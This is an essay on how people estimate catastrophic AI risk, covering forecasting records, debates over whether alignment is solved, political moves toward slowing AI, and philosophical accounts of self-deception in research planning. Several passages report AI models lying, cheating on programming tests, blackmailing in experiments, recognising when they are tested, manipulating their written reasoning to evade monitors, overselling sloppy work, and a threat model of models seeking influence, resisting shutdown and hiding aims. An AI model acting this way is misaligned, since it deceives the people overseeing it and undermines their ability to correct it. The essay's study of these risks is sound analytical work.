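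Pessimists have done better than most forecasters at predicting how fast AI would improve. In the 2022 forecasting tournament that put the risk of extinction from AI at about 3%, experts gave an average chance of 8.6% that an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. A group of people with excellent forecasting records gave it 2.3%. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. Yudkowsky had put the chance at 16% or more in late 2021, when Christiano put it at 8%. The result favours Yudkowsky's view of AI progress over Christiano's by a factor of about two, which is weak evidence.

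Stephanie Chan, an AI company employee who signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), an open letter about the speed of AI development, wrote that AI's progress still surprises her every few months "no matter how often I update my predictions". By the test Soares applied to himself, she should expect faster progress.

But predicting the speed of AI progress well doesn't show that someone is right about how dangerous AI is. A pessimist who expects fast progress to lead to catastrophe also has to show that powerful systems will pursue the wrong goals and that people will fail to notice or stop them. The Forecasting Research Institute, which ran the tournament, later found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the questions that had resolved and how much existential risk they expected.

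Safety can also progress more slowly or more quickly than capability. In 2021, forecasters in a contest organised by the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt expected the best AI system to solve about 13% of a set of competition maths problems by the following summer, but it solved about 50%. They also predicted how well image classifiers would withstand pictures designed to fool them, and the classifiers improved slightly less than expected, which is worrying alongside the faster progress in maths.

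Other surprises were reassuring. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a safety researcher, thinks the AI systems that improved so quickly understand human values "fairly innately" because they learn first from a vast amount of human writing. He told Transformer, in *No, alignment isn’t solved* (2026), that he had left his job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* (2026) reports a similar but smaller change of mind. Its writer's p(doom) fell over five years, mainly because of how language models turned out, but the writer guesses that alignment work is only 10–20% done and not on track to finish in time.

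### Whether alignment looks solvable

Jan Leike, who leads a team of alignment researchers at Anthropic, gives the best current argument for optimism in *Alignment is not solved* (2026). In early 2025, when the newest models lied, cheated on programming tests and blackmailed people in experiments, he wrote a worried memo to his colleagues. He says the memo "didn't age well".

Leike's main evidence comes from automated audits, in which one AI system tries to provoke a model into behaving badly and another judges the transcript. Between May and November 2025, Anthropic's new models did better and better on these audits, and OpenAI's and Google's improved too. Fairly simple additional training almost eliminated blackmail and similar behaviour.

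Anthropic investigated whether its models had only learned to recognise tests, as a pessimist might suspect. It found training data that made Claude Opus 4.5 much better at noticing when it was being tested. After the company removed the data, the model noticed tests less often and behaved better. If its good behaviour had been an act for the testers, one would expect it to have behaved worse. Leike still says researchers are working "on easy mode", because people can read and understand what today's models do. He considers the alignment of superhuman models unsolved and hopes AI researchers will help solve it.

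His colleague Evan Hubinger draws a darker conclusion from much the same evidence. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he agrees that most current models are fairly well aligned, but argues that they haven't yet met the conditions that would make alignment hard. At the beginning of 2024 he had listed three ways in which training could go wrong, each with a probability that it would be catastrophic:

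| Source of misalignment | Estimate in early 2024 | What Hubinger thought by late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Learning to predict text | 5–10% | Less likely, now 1–5% |
| Further training that brings out a harmful character | 10–15% | It has happened, but only in forms that are easy to detect |
| Training on long tasks in the real world | 20–25% | Developers have hardly done this yet |

He worries most about the last of these. An AI system trained to run a business for years would earn high grades by gaining money and influence and avoiding shutdown. It might also learn to hide its aims until its developers released it. Nobody could have observed this in 2025 if developers had done little of the training that would cause it.

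If the three risks are independent, the middle of each 2024 range gives a 37% chance that at least one is catastrophic. Lowering the first to 3% reduces this only to 34%. Hubinger did not combine his estimates, and they may overlap, but the calculation shows how someone can accept all the good news and stay worried. Hubinger said in September 2026 that he saw more than a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade, according to Singh's *What is superalignment and why are AI researchers raising concerns?* (2026).

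The more likely today's successes would have been even if alignment were hard, the less they should reassure people. Suppose someone starts out thinking there is a 40% chance that alignment is easy, and that successes like these had a 90% chance of happening if it is. If they think the successes had a 70% chance of happening if alignment is hard, they should raise their estimate that it is easy to 46%. If they think that chance was only 30%, they should raise their estimate to 67%.

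Hubinger can reasonably claim the smaller change for his first risk, because he and others had argued in early 2023 that predicting text was unlikely to produce a misaligned agent, but pessimists who expected trouble from models as capable as today's can't. Someone who became more worried in 2023, when Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened its users, should also have become less worried when later chatbots mostly didn't threaten theirs.

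In January 2026, David Dalrymple, who directs a research programme at a British government agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress on alignment. Transformer points out that a one-in-20 chance of extinction could still make AI the greatest danger humanity faces.

Researchers also disagree about how well today's models behave. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) complains that they do sloppy work and oversell the results. Its author often gives them difficult tasks whose results are hard to check, and admits that this makes such problems more common and more visible. An audit that looks for blackmail could miss these problems. Leike's graphs and this complaint can therefore both be accurate, but the complaint is more relevant to people who hope that AI will do alignment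 research, whose results are also often hard to check.

In *An Alien Mind* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that the company's GPT-6 Astra model was significantly better aligned than its predecessor. But OpenAI relies heavily on reading its models' written reasoning to check on them, and he said this was becoming less dependable. The models have become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. He concluded that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling up responsibly at full speed for much longer.

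His position makes sense because risk depends on how much damage a model can do as well as how often it misbehaves. A model that misbehaves half as often as the last one, but can do ten times as much damage when it does, is five times as dangerous. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) also argues that more capable models are better aligned, but that alignment has not improved enough to match the higher stakes. On present evidence, pessimists and optimists should both accept that alignment has gone better than many people feared and that the danger may be growing anyway.

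### Changing expectations about politics

Some of the bleakest estimates are largely forecasts about politics. A commenter under Bloom's essay called doom more than 99% likely and thought even a different history of the AI industry would only have delayed it. When someone challenged the figure, the commenter explained that it assumed business as usual, in which AI research continues until somebody builds an unaligned superintelligence. The commenter then made this conditional estimate nearly unconditional by adding that governments are far too incompetent to change course.

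Bloom's own pessimism rests partly on two similar beliefs. One is that almost none of the people who make the important decisions about AI take the risks seriously enough. The other is that any regulation will eventually fail, because people who never cared much about safety will find a way round it.

MIRI had held a similar view of politics but partly changed its mind. For years it had considered an international agreement to halt the most dangerous work so difficult that it placed more hope in alignment research. In 2023, the public and policymakers took warnings about extinction more seriously than MIRI had expected. At a US Senate forum, the majority leader opened by asking the guests for their p(doom). In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI explained that it had become somewhat more hopeful about such an agreement and more pessimistic about finding a technical solution in time.

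MIRI still thought that its policy work was very unlikely to save humanity, but every other plan it knew of looked even worse. People who call political action hopeless skip this comparison.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*. Metz and Ghaffary reported in *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt* (2026) that the signers included Pachocki and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. OpenAI and Anthropic supported the letter. Mowshowitz wrote in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026) that it noticeably increased his hope of survival, partly because he hadn't known such a letter could attract so much support.

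The letter asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools that people would need to control the pace of automated AI development. *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) went further than the letter by reporting that the signatories had urged the government to slow AI development. Someone can support developing these tools without wanting an immediate slowdown, so the number of signatures doesn't reveal how many employees wanted one.

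In September, Amodei went further and called on the companies to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk broadly backed him, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'* (2026). The White House did not back him, and President Trump said the industry already had enough regulation and the United States had to stay ahead of China.

David Sacks, who chairs the president's council of science advisers, attacked the plan in a post on 13 September, which Townhall reprinted as *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026). He argued that Anthropic and OpenAI are alone at the frontier of AI, so they can slow down if they are frightened. If they insisted on regulation first, he would regard their warnings as an attempt at regulatory capture, in which companies shape the rules to protect themselves from competitors. He had made the same charge against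 Anthropic a year earlier. Albergotti thought at the time that the company's leaders were sincere (*White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, 2025). Either way, a company's motives for warning of a danger don't determine how large the danger is.

These events count against the belief that nobody with power over AI would support slowing it down. They also weaken Bloom's belief about decision-makers, since a chief executive and a chief scientist publicly asked for limits on their own work. They provide much less evidence about whether limits would hold. Bloom predicted that regulation would fail after governments passed it, and neither the letter nor Amodei's appeal tested any regulation.

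A calculation with invented numbers shows how much the good news could matter. Suppose a successful slowdown requires the leading companies to support it (20%), the US government to agree if they do (20%), China to join if the US agrees (30%) and the resulting deal to work (50%). The chance of success is then 0.6%. If the companies' support becomes certain, it rises to 3%. Ignoring a fivefold improvement would be a serious mistake, but the slowdown would still probably not happen. The president's reaction might also lower the chance that the US government agrees. If that fell from 20% to 10%, the chance of success would be 1.5%.

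Political hopes can also fade. Soares became much more hopeful after a 2015 AI safety conference in Puerto Rico, where the spirit of cooperation impressed him, and for a time he gave humanity a double-digit chance of success. He lowered his estimate again when the political situation deteriorated and he decided that some of the important people there had understood less than he had thought. Both changes were reasonable given what he knew, and it would have been more suspicious if his estimate had never changed.

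Sacks's challenge also exposes a pessimistic assumption that is convenient for the companies, which is that slowing down alone is pointless because competitors will catch up. A company that assumes this can call for a slowdown and keep racing. The assumption may well be true. *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* (2026), a hostile article in The American Conservative, quotes Amodei making the best argument for it, that regulation would bind even the companies that refuse to cooperate. Sacks himself told CBS News that China would race ahead if American companies paused all development.

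But a company can slow down a little, and how much it risks by doing so depends on the size of its lead. A laboratory six months ahead of its nearest rival could spend one of those months on safety work and still be in front. Its rivals might do the same, and if they didn't, it would have learned that while losing only one month of its lead. Pachocki wrote that OpenAI would hold back on its own when necessary, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. A company that says it can't slow down alone should therefore be able to say how long a delay it has considered and what it thinks it would lose.

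## When a working assumption becomes self-deception

People deceive themselves about a working assumption when they come to believe it, or keep believing it, against their evidence because they want it to be true. They can plan around a convenient or even doubtful assumption without fooling themselves. A company that says it can't slow down alone, for example, may have studied the question honestly, and it may be right.

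### Two accounts of self-deception

On the older account, self-deception works like lying to someone else. A liar knows the truth and intentionally gets another person to believe something false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) sets out two puzzles that follow if the deceiver and the deceived are the same person. She would have to believe a claim and its opposite at the same time, and fall for a trick while knowing she was playing it.

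Defenders of this account keep the deceiver and the deceived apart, either by dividing the mind into parts or by letting time pass. Mele (1998) gives an example of the second kind in *Real Self-Deception*. Ike, a forgetful prankster, writes in his diary that he was brilliant in class that day, which he knows is false. Weeks later he reads the entry and believes it. Mele agrees that Ike deceived himself on purpose, but thinks ordinary self-deception is nothing like this.

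In Mele's own account, nobody has to intend anything. He lists four conditions that are together enough for a person to have deceived themselves into a belief:

- The belief is false.
- The person treated relevant evidence in a biased way because of what they wanted.
- This biased treatment caused the belief, and not through some freak chain of events.
- The evidence they have supports the opposite conclusion better.

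Mele describes several ways a wish can bias people. In one example, a journal rejects Don's paper, and he decides the referees misunderstood it. He sees only weeks later that they were right. In another, a historian who hopes Plato shared her views searches the texts for signs that he did and misses obvious signs that he didn't. An AI researcher could do the same by blaming her equipment for every failed experiment, or by running only the experiments she expects to succeed.

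Mele also describes a 1987 experiment by Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a serious breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article did not threaten, the difference was much smaller and went the other way. When the article described a milder danger, women who were heavy users were as convinced as the others. The threatened women may have read more critically, or less carefully, but there is no reason to think any of them set out to fool herself.

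Two of Mele's conditions need adjusting for plans about AI. Nobody can apply the first condition today, because nobody yet knows which assumptions about future systems are false. Mele doesn't consider the fourth necessary, because people who gather evidence selectively can end up with evidence that does favour what they wanted to believe. A laboratory that mainly looked for reassuring evidence therefore can't rule out self-deception by pointing out that most of its evidence is reassuring. Mele also counts a person as believing a claim only if they give it a probability above 50%. A wish that moves someone from 10% to 40% would not meet that standard, but it could still ruin a plan.

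Wishes don't always bias people. While writing his paper, Don may have wanted it to be finished just as much as he later wanted the referees to be wrong, yet he kept revising. Mele suggests that he cared more about avoiding a mistake while he was writing. The Stanford Encyclopedia gives the example of Josh, who loves a certain chocolate and doesn't want to learn that exploited farmers produce it. He needs a lot of evidence to be convinced, because he would lose a pleasure if he wrongly gave up the chocolate, but little if he wrongly kept eating it. If he worked for a fair-trade group, he would lose his credibility by being wrong, so he would consider the evidence more carefully.

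If this is right, we should expect self-deception in AI safety. A researcher who wrongly gives up an assumption loses years of work immediately, while one who wrongly keeps it may not find out for a decade, and most of the harm will fall on other people.

The two accounts also lead to different advice. Yudkowsky (2009) wrote *Don't Believe You'll Self-Deceive* in response to a reader who had consciously chosen to believe in God. He advised people to keep telling themselves that they can't get away with this, because they will then be more likely to fail if they try. One commenter objected that people who follow this advice will stop looking for cases where they have already deceived themselves. If Mele is right, that is a serious problem, because a person who never intended to deceive herself will get no warning from a rule against doing it deliberately. Being sincere doesn't protect her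 either, so she has to check how she has handled the evidence.

### Errors, lies and wishes

Suppose a company announces that its new AI model never sabotages its users' work, and the claim is false. If the company's tests had a bug that nobody had reason to suspect, it made an honest error. If its managers knew about the sabotage, they lied. If they skipped a test because they preferred not to know the result, and would admit this, they were wilfully ignorant. If they had several reports of sabotage and sincerely explained each one away, they deceived themselves.

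Unlike someone making an honest error, a self-deceived person already has the information she needs to see the truth. *Self-Deception* (Van Leeuwen, 2013) describes a businesswoman who sees signs that her firm is failing, maintains that things are picking up, and takes out a loan.

Wishful thinking is harder to separate from self-deception. Those who think self-deception is intentional can say that wishful thinking differs because it is unintentional. Mele suggests that the difference may lie only in how much contrary evidence the person has. If so, a person can move from wishful thinking to self-deception without changing her mind, simply because the evidence against her belief has grown. A researcher who assumed in 2021 that future models would not hide their reasoning had little evidence either way. If she still believes it after several years of evidence against it, her belief has become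 self-deception.

A person can rely on a comfortable improbability without believing anything false. Someone who says "this has a 10% chance, but I can't bear to plan for anything else" is honest about the odds, but she makes the mistake of choosing her plan for comfort.

### The fox and the grapes

People can also console themselves without getting any facts wrong. In the versions of Aesop's fable discussed earlier, only the fox who decides that the grapes are sour deceives himself about a fact. He was sure they were ripe until he failed to reach them, which gave him no evidence about their taste. The fox who calls them food for common animals reframes them, but he may not have changed his opinion of their taste. Bovens (2021), in *Self-Management*, compares this reframing to that of a smoker who finds the shop closed and reminds himself that smoking is unhealthy, which he knew all along.

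A researcher who gives up on a hard problem for an easier one may say that the easier problem will at least teach her something. If she would have agreed with that before she gave up, she has only changed how she frames her work. But if she says that the hard problem will probably turn out not to matter, she has changed a belief, and she should be able to say what she learned that changed it.

A new frame can gradually alter a belief. Bovens imagines a friend who always flies from New York to Boston, a trip of about four hours door to door, until her company makes her take the train. She may then start to think mostly about the times when flying was slow. If she only thinks about those times more often, her focus has changed, but if she says the trip takes six hours by air when someone asks, her belief has changed too. A simple check is to answer the same forecasting question before and after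 a disappointment. If only the frame has changed, the two forecasts will match.

Acting on an assumption can also lead people to believe it. Bovens describes a 1950s experiment in which the psychologist Leon Festinger and a colleague had people do a boring task and then tell the next participant that it was enjoyable. People who were paid little for saying so were more likely than those who were paid a lot to say afterwards that they really had enjoyed the task. Bovens explains that the well-paid participants could tell themselves they had said it for the money, while the others needed a different explanation.

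A researcher who spends years working from an unlikely assumption may need to explain to herself why. If she has written down that the assumption has a 10% chance of being true and that the possible benefit justifies the work, she already has an explanation. Otherwise, the easiest explanation is that she must think the assumption is likely.

### Six tests

These accounts suggest six tests for a plan that rests on a favourable assumption:

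1. The planner has written the assumption down with a probability.
2. The planner's unconditional estimate has not risen since adopting it.
3. The planner has counted all the assumptions that the plan needs.
4. The planner has named some evidence that would end the plan.
5. Alternatives still get attention.
6. The people exposed to the risk know about the assumption.

A planner who writes down a probability can justify the work without believing in it. The written record also makes the second test possible, because people who have changed their minds often misremember what they used to think.

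Choosing a plan should not change the unconditional estimate, because the choice is not evidence that the plan's assumptions are true. Good work may raise the estimate slightly, but a larger rise usually means that the planner now finds the assumption more likely, which requires evidence. Raising the assumption's probability from 10% to 70% changes the odds from 1:9 to 7:3, which requires observations that are 21 times as likely if the assumption is true as if it is false.

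Such a rise should also be uncommon. Someone who says 10% should expect her future estimates to average 10%, since otherwise she should change her estimate now. She should therefore give herself at most a one-in-seven chance of ever honestly reaching 70%, because that chance alone contributes the full 10% to the average. If half of the researchers who start at 10% on unrelated assumptions end up at 70%, something other than evidence has probably influenced them.

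Counting the assumptions is necessary because, as an earlier section showed, each can look reasonable when the whole plan does not.

Naming evidence in advance makes it harder to explain that evidence away. Mele gives the example of Sam, who trusts his wife, Sally, although a friend has seen her at a theatre with another man. Sam reasons that Sally would hide an affair, so he takes the public outing as a sign that she isn't having one. But he would hardly have been reassured to learn that she was meeting the man in secret. If an observation would make a person more confident, its absence should make them less confident.

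The test about alternatives guards against a bias that affects even people who don't believe their own assumption. Mele reports that people testing a hypothesis tend to look for confirming examples more than disconfirming ones, even if they hold the hypothesis only tentatively. Somebody therefore has to look for evidence against the assumption.

The last test rests partly on a moral argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia cites a 1982 paper by Linehan, which argues that people must examine the beliefs they act on in proportion to the harm those actions could do to others. The test also has a practical basis, because people who would suffer from a mistake have a motive to look for problems that the planner would prefer not to find.

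### Four invented cases

A plan can pass some of these tests and fail others, and passing is sometimes worth very little. Joan and Peter are researchers, and Ruth is a campaigner.

| Test | Joan, who says 10% | Peter, who now says 70% | The laboratory | Ruth, who is certain of doom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written down with a probability | Yes | Yes | Yes, one by one | Yes, at 100% |
| Estimate has not risen | Yes | No | Nobody kept a record | Yes, but it can't rise |
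| Assumptions counted | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Evidence named | Yes | Yes | Yes, but it can change the list | No |
| Alternatives get attention | From colleagues | From colleagues | Very little | No |
| Exposed people know | Yes | Yes | In part | Yes |

Joan is working on the assumption that people will be able to read an AI system's intentions from its internal activity, even if the system is far more capable than they are. She gives this a 10% chance and says so in every grant application. She doesn't believe the assumption, so she can't have deceived herself into believing it. She has also planned an experiment that has a 90% chance of succeeding if the assumption is true and a 40% chance if it is false. Success would raise her estimate to 20%. Failure would lower it to about 2%, and she has told her funder that she would then stop.

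Two of the tests are too strict if Joan takes them literally. Her estimate ought to rise if the experiment succeeds, so only a rise that the evidence can't explain should count as failing the test. She also spends no time on alternatives, but that is reasonable if other people work on them and she reads their results.

Peter also started at 10%. Two years later his team, his funding and his next three papers depend on the assumption, and he gives it 70%. He is open about this figure, and he would pass every test if nobody had kept a record of the original 10%. Suppose his notebook records three successful experiments, each twice as likely if the assumption is true, and two failures, each half as likely if it is true. If the results are independent, together they double the odds, and he should now say 18%. Blaming both failures on faulty equipment would raise that to 47%, which still leaves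 23 points of his estimate unexplained.

Peter might have an innocent explanation. Perhaps he chose the original 10% carelessly, or has learned things about the field that he never wrote down. He could ask for an estimate from a colleague who has seen the same evidence but has no stake in the plan. If she says 20%, he should find out why their estimates differ before he relies on his own.

A laboratory wants to release a powerful model and will run out of money if it doesn't. Its safety case, a structured argument that the model is safe enough to release, depends on four favourable assumptions, such as that the model can't tell when people are testing it. The laboratory gives each assumption a 90% chance of being true and calls each one likely. If the assumptions are independent, the chance that all four are true is only about 66%, but no team is responsible for calculating it.

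An investigator should check whether the laboratory treats good and bad results alike, because a financial motive alone doesn't prove that it is deceiving itself. Suppose a test wrongly passes a dangerous model 20% of the time. If the staff accept every pass but rerun a failed test up to twice, because a failure might be a glitch, the dangerous model has a 49% chance of passing. Each rerun can seem sensible, so this can happen without anyone intending it.

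The biologist Robert Trivers blamed the Challenger space shuttle disaster on this kind of organisational self-deception, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. NASA had strong incentives to see the risk as small, and its safety unit mishandled data showing that seals in the booster rockets were unsafe at certain temperatures. Some people at NASA knew better, but the decision-makers discounted them and their evidence. The invented laboratory may not even have a dissenter, since every team could be right about its own 90%. Philosophers disagree about whether a group can hold a belief that none of its members holds, but outsiders can ask for the combined figure without settling that question.

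The last test is too strict for the laboratory if it means publishing everything, because a full account of the weak points would help attackers. The laboratory could instead show the details to an independent auditor and publish the combined probability. Bovens sees no harm in a divided mind as long as the person doesn't "stake the farm" on the hopeful half. A job candidate, for example, can walk into the interview sure of success if she hasn't resigned from her present job. The laboratory's hopeful assumption, however, puts other people at risk if it is wrong.

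Ruth campaigns for a halt to AI development and says that doom is certain. Philosophers call it "twisted" self-deception when people come to hold an unwelcome belief against the evidence, like a jealous husband who becomes convinced that his wife is unfaithful. Mele's idea that people guard against the mistakes they most fear can explain the husband, who fears looking like a fool more than accusing her unfairly. Ruth may likewise fear false reassurance much more than a false alarm. Gloom can also be attractive for the other reasons given in the previous section.

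Ruth's case shows that the test about rising estimates only works for optimists. It should cover any change in either direction that the evidence can't explain. Even then, it would miss Ruth, because her estimate is exactly 100% and no evidence can lower it. She passes the last test because she warns everybody, but she isn't giving them an accurate picture of the risk.

Yet Ruth keeps campaigning, which would be pointless if doom were certain. Some philosophers would take this as a sign that she doesn't believe what she says. Mele would allow that she might believe it and also suspect that she is wrong. She may mean only that doom is certain unless governments act. Or she may be exaggerating for effect, in which case she is misleading her audience rather than herself. A friend could find out by asking her privately how probable she thinks doom is.

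### Arnold's remedies

At the end of *Optimistic Assumptions, Longterm Planning, and “Cope”*, Arnold recommends habits for avoiding the mistakes his players made. He is more hopeful about researchers who list their foundational assumptions and ask what they would do if those assumptions were wrong and the plan failed. He thinks they should let themselves grieve for assumptions that turn out to be illusions. He also wants them to turn the beliefs that matter most to their plans into predictions they can check, and to learn from mentors who disagree with one another.

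Arnold admits that he had not yet achieved a result he could point to and say "okay this clearly helps". He became good at a calibration game within a couple of hours, but the skill didn't transfer very well to questions he cared about. So researchers who practise on trivia should not expect their judgment about AI to improve much.

The planning experiments described earlier give mixed support for asking what would happen if a plan failed. In a similar exercise, students who pictured how an assignment could run late were no longer overoptimistic, but their predictions were no more accurate. Listing reasons for failure did not reliably reduce overconfidence.

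Recording predictions has the clearest benefit because it can expose a problem quickly. Suppose a researcher makes ten independent predictions at 70% confidence and only four come true. A calibrated forecaster would do that badly about 5% of the time. The predictions have to be about things that happen soon, such as the results of next month's experiments. A good record is only weak evidence that she is right about superintelligence, but a bad one is a good reason to doubt her other estimates.

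Philosophers disagree about how well people can guard against their own biases. Mele thinks people can control some of them, while Dana Nelkin has argued that the process he describes is too complex to expect of anyone. Other philosophers recommend having a trusted community check one's beliefs, but this helps only if the community doesn't share the wish behind them. The Stanford Encyclopedia warns that people who want the same thing can protect one another from bad news, which makes their shared belief harder to escape, so Peter's disinterested colleague is a better check than his own team.

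### The cost of constant doubt

People who question their assumptions every day may get little else done. Carlsmith worries that a mind can use its reasoning for other purposes, such as managing social life or a sense of self, while still presenting the result as a search for truth. But he also says that careful, fresh thinking takes more effort than relying on earlier conclusions and isn't always worth it. He thinks it is most valuable on difficult, important subjects. AI risk is both, but a researcher can still choose when to review her assumptions about it. If she does so for one week every six months, it takes about 4% of her time, and she can work on the plan wholeheartedly for the rest.

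A stronger objection is that a group may benefit when its members overrate their own approaches. *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?* (Wu and O'Connor, 2021) discusses the example of stomach ulcers. In the early 20th century, scientists disagreed about whether acid or bacteria caused them. A flawed 1954 study persuaded the field that bacteria could not live in the stomach, and scientists did not correct the mistake until the 1980s. A few stubborn believers in the bacterial theory might have corrected it much sooner.

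In *Confirmation Bias and Group Learning*, Gabriel and O'Connor (2026) tested this idea in computer simulations. Each simulated scientist chooses between two arms of a slot machine, one that pays out 50% of the time and another 49.9%. In every round, she pulls the arm she thinks is better 1,000 times and shares her results with the group. The group fails if a run of bad luck turns everyone against the better arm, because then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake.

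Gabriel and O'Connor gave the scientists a confirmation bias, which made them more likely to ignore a colleague's result if it surprised them. A scientist with a mild bias had a 56% chance of accepting a result she had considered 10% likely, while one with the strongest bias had a 17% chance. Biased groups took longer to agree but settled on the better arm more often, because some members kept testing it after a run of bad luck. But when the scientists rejected surprising results outright, some groups never agreed.

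Zollman (2009) found a similar limit in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity*. Either extreme beliefs or restricted information can keep scientists working on different theories for a useful length of time, but the two together prevent them from ever agreeing. In a later talk at the LSE, he said that biased communities can outperform unbiased ones, but that small changes in their social structure can make them perform terribly.

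These models support Peter less than he might hope. In Gabriel and O'Connor's simulations, the scientists sometimes ignore other people's results but always learn from their own. Peter explained away his own failed experiments, and nobody learned from them. The simulated scientists also get clear feedback thousands of times, and the worst they can do is settle for a slightly worse option. Alignment researchers get much weaker feedback and may have only a few years. Gabriel and O'Connor note that a group that must settle on a decent option to act may do better with less stubborn members.

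The group also may not need anyone to be overconfident. In *The Mix Matters*, Justin, Šešelja and colleagues built a similar model that separates what scientists believe from what they work on. When all the scientists worked on whatever they thought most likely to succeed, groups did better if members stuck to their views despite disagreement. When scientists were willing to explore other options, becoming less confident didn't harm the group. Joan can add this kind of variety to the field while keeping her honest estimate of 10%.

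There may not be enough people like Joan, though. Wu and O'Connor point out that scientists have too little incentive to explore unpopular ideas, since they bear the burden while everyone shares the benefit. Overconfidence may be what keeps some of those ideas alive. If a field talked its members out of their overconfidence, it would have to pay people to work on approaches that will probably fail, or it could end up with everyone working on the same few approaches.

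Whether a person's overconfidence does harm also depends on what they decide. A court can work well with biased lawyers as long as the judge and jury are open-minded, and Cardiff University's *How should we live our intellectual lives* extends this idea to managers, moderators and editors. Peter can overrate his approach without doing much damage if his funders don't overrate it too. At the laboratory, the people who argue for releasing the model also decide whether to release it, so there is no such safeguard unless someone outside the laboratory reviews the safety case.
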